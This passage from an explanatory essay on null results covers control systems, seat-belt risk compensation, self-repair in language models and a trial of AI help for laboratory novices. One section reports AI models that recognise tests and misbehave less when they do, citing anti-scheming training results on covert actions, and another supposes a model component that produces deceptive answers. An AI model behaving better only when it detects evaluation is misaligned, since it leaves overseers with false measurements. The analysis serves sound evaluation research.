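Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, extends the problem to all control systems, which measure a quantity and act to keep it near a target. A room thermostat is a simple case. Suppose an unheated house is exactly as warm as the air outside (W), and the heating adds H degrees, so the room temperature is

T = W + H

The thermostat aims for 20 degrees and adjusts the heating in proportion to the gap:

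rate of change of H = k × (20 − T)

where k determines how fast it responds. If it is 5 degrees outside, the heating settles at 15 degrees, and if it is 10 degrees outside, it settles at 10. The room stays close to 20 either way.

Heating obviously warms the room, but in this system the two are uncorrelated. The heating rises when the room is slightly too cold and falls when it is slightly too warm. Over a period in which the heating ends at the level where it began, it passes through each level as often on the way up as on the way down. A given level of heating therefore goes with a cold room as much as with a warm one. Kennaway proves this by averaging H times its rate of change over a period of length t, which gives

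(final H² − initial H²) / 2t

This is zero if the heating, H, starts and ends at the same level. The average rate of change of H is then also zero, so H is uncorrelated with its rate of change, and therefore with T.

The other correlations follow from this. If T and H are uncorrelated, the variance of the outdoor temperature is the sum of their variances. Suppose the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the thermostat keeps the room temperature's standard deviation down to 0.2 degrees. The table compares the results with those from Kennaway's simulation of an abstract controller of the same type.

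| Pair of variables | Direct effect? | Correlation in the house | In Kennaway's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | Yes | 0 | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.04 | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | No, only through the room | −0.999 | −0.999 |

The weather has a negligible net effect on the room while the thermostat works. The heating has a large effect, even though these correlations make it look useless. If it broke down on a day when it was 5 degrees outside, the room would cool to 5 degrees. The heating looks useless because it works hardest in the coldest weather, much as aspirin can look useless if doctors give it mainly to people at high risk.

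More data would not help, and a better thermostat would make the correlation between weather and room temperature even weaker. Adjusting for the weather would help only if the researcher could also measure nearly everything else that warms or cools the room, such as sunshine and visitors. In Kennaway's simulation, the controlled quantity exactly equals the controller's output plus all outside disturbances. But when he treated a tenth of the disturbances' variance as unmeasured, the correlation between the controlled quantity and the sum of the output and the measured disturbances fell from 1 to 0.132, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the variation left in the controlled quantity.

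Kennaway thinks control systems are everywhere in the life and social sciences. But his investigation is theoretical, and he leaves open how much these systems distort the analysis of real data on genes or brains.

### Effects that change sign

Effects can also cancel without a controller, as in the earlier example of predators whose effect on their prey changes sign. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that this cancellation doesn't need finely tuned numbers, because it comes from how the system moves between states. The paper acknowledges, however, that exact cancellation is probably rare.

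The argument about fine tuning seems too strong. Suppose an effect is +1 during a share w of the time and −1 during the rest. The average effect is

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The average effect is within 0.05 of zero only if w is between 47.5% and 52.5%. Unless something in the system keeps the two phases about equally long, a balance this close is a coincidence. But a much looser balance still weakens the association. If the system spends 60% of its time in one phase, the average effect is 0.2, a fifth of its strength in either phase. Detecting it then takes about 25 times as many observations as detecting the effect within one phase.

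The problem gets worse if researchers can't observe which phase the system is in. *When Dependence Disappears* also proves that, in systems that mix their states thoroughly, any association between one variable now and another later fades to zero as the gap grows. A study that measures the outcome too late can therefore find no association, even in a system with no randomness. Unmeasured variables cause trouble in simpler systems too. *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* tested a method that relies on faithfulness and found that, with many unmeasured variables, it could predict worse than simple baselines.

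### Safer cars and riskier driving

People can also offset a change by adapting to it, which is called risk compensation when the change was meant to make them safer. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had done this after the government required safety devices in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but Peltzman found that regulation had not reduced deaths. His data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. In the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit from the regulation, and that they found only afterwards that drivers' behaviour had offset it.

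Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, describes such responses with a number, f, which we can write as

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change

If f is 0, the device works as well as engineers expected. Drivers' behaviour cancels half of the gain if f is −0.5, and the whole gain if f is −1. Peltzman estimated that f was close to −1.

Other researchers disagreed about the size of the offset. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits seemed much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz,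 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of an offset.

A good way to look for risk compensation is to study people whom the device can't protect. Seat belts do nothing for pedestrians and cyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in these groups should rise. Cohen and Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), using data from all US states between 1983 and 1997. Higher belt use significantly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among others. Some earlier studies had found more deaths where more people wore belts, but Cohen and Einav think this is because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. The association disappeared after they allowed for this.

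"No significant effect" on pedestrians is itself a null result, so it doesn't exclude a small offset, but a complete offset looks unlikely. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 people in cars each year. About 5,000 people outside cars died on the roads each year, so their deaths would have to rise by 30–60% to cancel the benefit. The government had predicted 5,536 lives saved. If that was the right expectation, f would be between −0.73 and −0.46, but the government may have overestimated the benefit of belts.

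Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. They studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving more aggressively.

Their data can't support this. In a footnote, they estimate that airbags reduced the probability of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. They compare the estimate with an official prediction of up to 40%, which is less than one standard error away. Elsewhere, they give the official prediction for injuries as 20%, which matches their estimate. Only 16 accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or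 worse. Even if airbags reduced injuries by 40% with no change in driving, a study this imprecise would have only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. Winston and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reject partial or complete offsetting, but they also can't reject the possibility that there was none.

They do cite more direct evidence that drivers adapt. In one study, taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the cars in front more closely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to drive faster when their cars are safer, so this is weak evidence about commuters.

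People adapt to safety devices, but most of the evidence suggests that this cancels only part of the benefit, so a null result in this field is more likely to come from a weak study than from a perfect offset. Some psychologists have suggested that drivers, like thermostats, hold risk at a fixed target, which would give every safety device an f of −1, but the seat belt studies count against this.

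### Language models that make up for a missing part

Researchers often study a language model by disabling one of its parts and checking whether its answers change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that other parts can make up for the missing one, which is now called self-repair. The answers may therefore stay the same even if the disabled part had been contributing to them.

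A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. The model uses the final total to score every possible next word. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's own output added to the score of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output from an unrelated prompt and measured how far the score fell.

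Replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so we would expect the score to fall by at least as much as the layer had added. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. In one example, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Some other late layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so it had not learned to compensate by training with parts missing.

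Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several families of models when they disabled single attention heads, which are much smaller than layers. They measured it as

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's own contribution

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so its prediction improved without the head. For one head in the model Pythia-410M, there was no clear relationship between how much it contributed and how much disabling it changed the score.

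Part of the repair is surprisingly passive. Before computing the scores, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Disabling a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. If q is the old size divided by the new one, L is the original score and d is the head's contribution, then for a head with no later parts to respond to it

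change in score = (q − 1) × L − q × d

Suppose L is 10 and d is 0.5. If the size stays the same, q is 1 and the score falls by 0.5. If q is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.31. If q is 1.05, it falls by 0.025, so the rescaling offsets 95% of the loss of the head's contribution, although no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

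Disabling a part therefore shows how well the model works without it. Suppose developers disable a component that they suspect of producing deceptive answers, and the answers stay the same. They can conclude that disabling the component won't stop the deception, but the component may still have been producing the deceptive answers before they disabled it. But repair is usually incomplete, so averaging over many prompts should often reveal at least a small effect.

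### When a model recognises more tests

Evaluation awareness can similarly hide a change in an AI model's behaviour. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model 1,000 times each, and neither version misbehaves when it recognises a test. The older version recognises 10% of the tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The newer version recognises 50% of the tests and misbehaves in 18% of the rest. Both versions therefore misbehave in 90 tests, even though the newer one misbehaves more often when it doesn't recognise a test.

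| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests recognised | 100 | 500 |
| Misbehaviour when recognised | 0 | 0 |
| Tests not recognised | 900 | 500 |
| Misbehaviour when not recognised | 90 (10%) | 90 (18%) |
| Measured rate of misbehaviour | 9% | 9% |

The developer sees no difference between the versions, but if the model never mistakes real use for a test, misbehaviour in real use has risen from 10% to 18%. Running a million tests would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, which is 9%.

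An exact match like this would normally be a coincidence. If the newer version recognised 40% of the tests, the measured rate would be 10.8%, and if it recognised 60%, the rate would be 7.2%. But developers can produce a match without meaning to. If they keep adjusting a model until it misbehaves in no more than 9% of tests, they tend to keep the measured rate near that limit, and they will accept a version whether it has become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

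In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. By the arithmetic of the invented example, awareness could explain all of the improvement only if the model had gone from recognising no tests to recognising about 97% of them, though a smaller increase could still explain a large part.

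The problem has since become serious enough to make some tests uninformative, as happened when Apollo tested Claude 4.6.

### How to find an offset

The most direct check is to measure the steps between the cause and the outcome. A driver's following distance can change even if the accident rate doesn't, and a heating bill can rise while the room temperature stays the same. Kennaway describes a systematic version, the test for the controlled variable. Researchers apply a disturbance that ought to change a quantity, and if it hardly moves, they look for something else that moved the opposite way. For example, a candle next to a thermostat won't warm the thermostat for long, because the heating will turn down and the rest of the room will get colder.

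Measuring intermediate steps fails to reveal an offset if nobody measures the right step, or if the change in that step is too small to measure. In a good control system, for example, the gap between the actual value and the target drives the whole response but may be too small to detect. A change in an intermediate step also doesn't prove that the offset was large. Taxi drivers who follow other cars more closely may still have fewer accidents if their brakes have improved enough.

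Researchers can also block the compensating path. They can hold the heating at one level and check if the weather now changes the room temperature. In a language model, they can disable one head and hold the outputs of all later parts at their original values. But they may miss a second path. Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair remained when they held every later part fixed except the rescaling step. Blocking a path can also push a system into a state it would never normally reach. For example, if researchers overwhelm an animal's temperature control, they may learn more about heatstroke than about how the animal normally stays cool.

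Varying the dose can reveal a cancelled effect when the compensation has a limit. If the heating can add at most 20 degrees, the room will stay at 20 degrees until the outdoor temperature falls below zero, and will then cool along with the weather. This check doesn't help if both effects grow in proportion to the dose. If a dose of 1 adds two cases of a disease by one path and prevents two by another, a dose of 3 adds six and prevents six. When the outcome is an injury or illness, researchers often can't ethically use a dose high enough to overwhelm the compensation.

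Another option is to measure before the system has had time to respond. Suppose someone opens a window that would cool the room by 5 degrees if the heating stayed the same, and the thermostat's response time (1/k) is ten minutes. After t minutes, the room is 5 × e^(−t/10) degrees too cold. That is 1.8 degrees after ten minutes and 0.25 after half an hour, but only about 0.01 after an hour, so hourly readings would miss the effect. Andersen gives a faster example, in which a process recovers in 50 milliseconds but the instrument takes a reading only every 500 milliseconds.

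Measuring early can't reveal compensation that happens immediately, such as the rescaling in a language model. It can also mislead if the two effects have different delays, because an early measurement may show a benefit before any harm appears. Even fast measurements don't always show a correlation. Kennaway simulated disturbances that changed ten times as fast as his controller could respond, and the first controller's output was still uncorrelated with the quantity it was controlling. Experimenters will learn more by making a sudden change and watching what follows than by only collecting correlations.

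Splitting the data by subgroup reveals effects that differ between people or situations. In the evaluation example, separating the recognised tests from the others shows the rise from 10% to 18%. But the evaluators have to know which tests the model recognised, and the model may not mention this in its output. Suppose it mentions only half of them. The evaluators would then compare 90 cases of misbehaviour in 950 apparently unrecognised tests with 90 in 750, or 9.5% with 12%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so they would get a null result again.

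The split can also be unfair, because if a model mostly recognises the tests with the strongest temptation to misbehave, the remaining tests will make it look safer than it is. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing the versions on the same scenarios, with and without the clues that reveal a test.

When effects change sign over time, researchers need to split the data by the state of the system, which they often can't observe. *When Dependence Disappears* recommends methods that reconstruct the hidden states from the history of the measured variables. One of these, convergent cross mapping, finds times when one variable behaved similarly and checks whether the other did too at those times. If so, the variables are probably causally connected, even if they are uncorrelated overall. But critics have shown that the method can fail when records are short or noisy, or when both variables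 follow the same outside cycle, such as the seasons.

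## What a trial of AI help for laboratory novices showed

AI models now do better than experts on many written tests of biology, and governments and AI companies worry that these models could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined part of this concern by testing whether AI help improves novices' performance in a laboratory, and found no significant benefit. What we can conclude from this result depends on which of the four views of null results we take.

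### The trial

The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. Participants came to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or help from other people.

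The five tasks together imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
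|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the p-value was 0.025. But this is one of 12 comparisons that Hong and colleagues report without correcting for multiple testing, so it is only weak evidence that AI helped.

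### Too few successes

Completing all three core tasks was much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

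To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people per arm would have to be

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

That is more than three times as many as took part. The researchers used an exact test because successes were so rare, and that test would have required about 280.

The trial rules out the planned effect if we measure it in percentage points. The plan assumed a gain of 21.6 points, and the 95% interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9. But the planned effect was also a 2.15-fold increase, and the trial doesn't rule that out, because it is inside the interval for the ratio. Doubling a very low success rate adds only a few points. The gain in points is more useful for estimating how many extra novices would succeed under the trial's conditions. The ratio may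 be a better guide to people who have more than eight weeks and would succeed more often even without AI, although nobody has tested whether the ratio stays the same for them.

### What each view concludes

The trial has not shown whether AI helps novices complete the core tasks, because AI could have more than doubled their success rate or cut it to a quarter of what it would have been.

Using faithfulness to infer that there is no causal path requires a true absence of association, and nine successes are far too few to establish one. The absence of any causal path was also implausible from the start. Participants in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and got step-by-step instructions, so it would be strange if the models had affected nobody's work. As with the pill and thrombosis, even a precise null result would mainly be evidence that the net effect was small.

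A claim about the effect's size needs an equivalence margin. The researchers did not set one, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices would be meaningful. An equivalence test at the 5% level would use the 90% interval, which has an upper end of about 2.2 if we calculate it the same way as the published interval. The trial could therefore rule out a threefold increase but not a twofold one. Even this limit is fragile, because two more successes in the AI group would have raised the upper end of the 95% interval from 2.6 to about 3.5.

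For the fourth view, the table gives likelihood ratios for several possible effects on the core tasks, using the underlying success rate that best fits the data in each case.

| If AI multiplied success by | Likelihood ratio against no effect | A 50% probability falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3% |

The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold increase and fairly weak evidence against a doubling. It provides almost no evidence about whether AI helped a little.

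Before the result was known to them, 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with a good track record took part in a survey that Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median predictions were that 12% of the novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They also estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

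This change reflects more than the evidence about AI. The forecasters had also learned that novices without AI did worse than expected, which is reassuring whether or not AI helps. They had seen one another's forecasts too, which may have drawn their estimates together.

### The estimate chosen afterwards

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. In this model, the estimated effect of AI is to multiply success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helps at all is 86%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

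The upper limit hardly depends on this later analysis. For the core sequence, it is 2.62 in the planned analysis and 2.35 in the later one. (The limit for a typical task is also 2.62, by coincidence.) The planned analysis alone is therefore evidence against an increase of more than about 2.6-fold.

The best estimate depends on it much more, rising from 0.79 to 1.32, and the lower limit rises from 0.24 to 0.69. This happens because the model assumes that AI has somewhat similar effects on different tasks, so good results in cell culture raise the estimate for the whole sequence. The assumption is reasonable, since the same people used the same AI models throughout. But the chat records suggest that AI was much better at explaining cell culture than at choosing DNA fragments, so the tasks may have less in common than the model assumes.

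The limit for a single task also doesn't apply to the whole sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9.

### More progress, and possible offsets

People with AI also tended to get further in the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. The steps are not independent, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. If they were independent and AI had no effect, this result would almost never happen by chance. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. The 22 steps also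 leave out a milestone for virus production, registered in advance, which 13.0% of the AI group reached, compared with 13.2% of the group without AI.

AI might have helped at one stage and hindered at another, leaving little net effect. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner but requested the correct materials no more often than the other group. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group also made fewer internet searches. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

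The idea that AI gave people a faster start but then misled them, or kept them from better sources, is conjecture. People in the AI group still used video sites often, and asking for the wrong materials sooner may not have hurt their results. They did slightly worse than the others on the DNA task, but the gap of 12 successes against 14 could easily be chance. Researchers could test the idea by giving some participants AI answers that an expert had corrected. If those participants did much better than people with the uncorrected answers, bad advice would be a likely reason for the null result.

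Hong and colleagues also found that people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, which they take as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI use and its benefit. This is another weak null result. The odds of success rose 1.39-fold for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may have helped a lot. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit, as in the aspirin example.

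### Earlier null results on planning

Two studies had already reported null results in early 2024, but they tested planning and research instead of laboratory work. The first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came from the research organisation RAND and used models from the summer of 2023. It had teams play attackers and compared the plans of those with and without a chatbot. According to AI CERTs, a vendor of AI training, the teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale (p = 0.64). If this is an ordinary two-sided p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.1 to 0.7 points, so the chatbots could have made the plans somewhat better or worse.

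In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) criticised how people had interpreted the study. It had only 15 teams of three, and none produced a plan that was likely to succeed. Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so the researchers added a group that was very experienced with AI models. This group scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Differences this large between teams make it hard to detect any effect of the chatbots. They also suggest that the teams' skill at elicitation may have limited how much the chatbots could help, though Walsh notes that the added group was also good at reading the research literature.

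The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested GPT-4. Fifty biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only the internet. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

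Walsh reports that most of the criticism was about OpenAI's use of the Bonferroni correction. If OpenAI counted five measures on five tasks for two groups of people, there were 50 tests, and each needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, a test would have had an 80% chance of meeting that threshold only if GPT-4 improved scores by at least about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 without the correction.

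This correction makes false reassurance rarer in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's tests, which start by assuming that a capability is present. OpenAI started by assuming that GPT-4 gave no help, so the correction made its trial more likely to miss a real effect. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, writing that in tests of dangerous capabilities, such a miss may be far worse than a false alarm.

### From the data to the headline

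Descriptions of these results often claimed more than the data supported. RAND's abstract says that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which allows for a change too small for the study to measure. But according to Walsh, the final report and press release said that language models do not increase the risk, although the study had tested only planning. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item, described existing models as "not capable" of helping.

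OpenAI's summary was that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", and the news site The Decoder repeated the phrase. Claiming an upper limit with "at most" requires a confidence interval and a reason to call every effect inside it mild. The data fit better with OpenAI's other statements, that the uplift was too small to be conclusive and that the company did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

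Hong and colleagues were more careful, concluding that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is still a little strong, because the planned analysis does not rule out a doubling, which many people would call substantial. Elsewhere, Hong and colleagues write that AI "did improve" cell culture, although the result of the main analysis of that task was not statistically significant.

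The trial team's public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is a good description if "large" means threefold or more. But the summary also says AI's effect for the average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4, without mentioning that this range comes from the unplanned analysis. The planned analysis did not rule out that AI made success much less likely.

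The trial seems to have received little press coverage. One article had the headline *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The figure is correct, but 55% of people without AI also succeeded at that task. The headline omits the comparison group and the fact that the main result was null.

### Why this null result ages

The models in this trial changed before it ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the last session, and participants could use it from then on. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A trial of aspirin from the 1980s is still useful because aspirin has not changed, but results about AI models can go out of date sooner.

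Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to a trial co-author writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies can repeat for every model. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

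When models are improving, null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped novices, we could expect more capable later models to help them too, unless developers blocked that help. But later models may help even if the mid-2025 ones did not. Suppose a newer model's effect typically differs from that of its mid-2025 predecessor by a factor of two in either direction. Adding this uncertainty to the trial's own raises the upper limit for the core tasks from just under 3 to about 5. Even that limit is probably too low, because newer models are more likely to be better than worse.

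Whether better models would change the result depends partly on why the novices failed, which the trial can't determine. If the main reason was that the models gave them wrong sequences and materials, better models could remove the obstacle quickly. But better written advice might make little difference if they failed because handling cells takes practice. Hong and colleagues also expect people to become better at getting help from AI, and participants had room to improve, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

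AI has helped novices more in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices eight sets of written, coding and analysis problems. Those with AI models did significantly better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do, but the trial's null result cannot be extended to planning or design. In 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards making biological weapons. The title is nearly the opposite of what RAND had announced about older models the year before.

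The forecasters expected slow change in the laboratory. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. But Parry and colleagues point out that AI models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

The success rate of people without AI should stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on which models exist. Experts had disagreed widely about this rate, and the median virologist predicted 30%. A future trial can now plan for a rate near 7% and recruit enough people to detect a doubling. The METR post also argues that the trial was informative because it surprised so many experts, and that the result suggests the risk in mid-2025 was lower than written tests had implied. The table of likelihood ratios supports this for anyone who had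 expected AI to make novices several times as likely to succeed.
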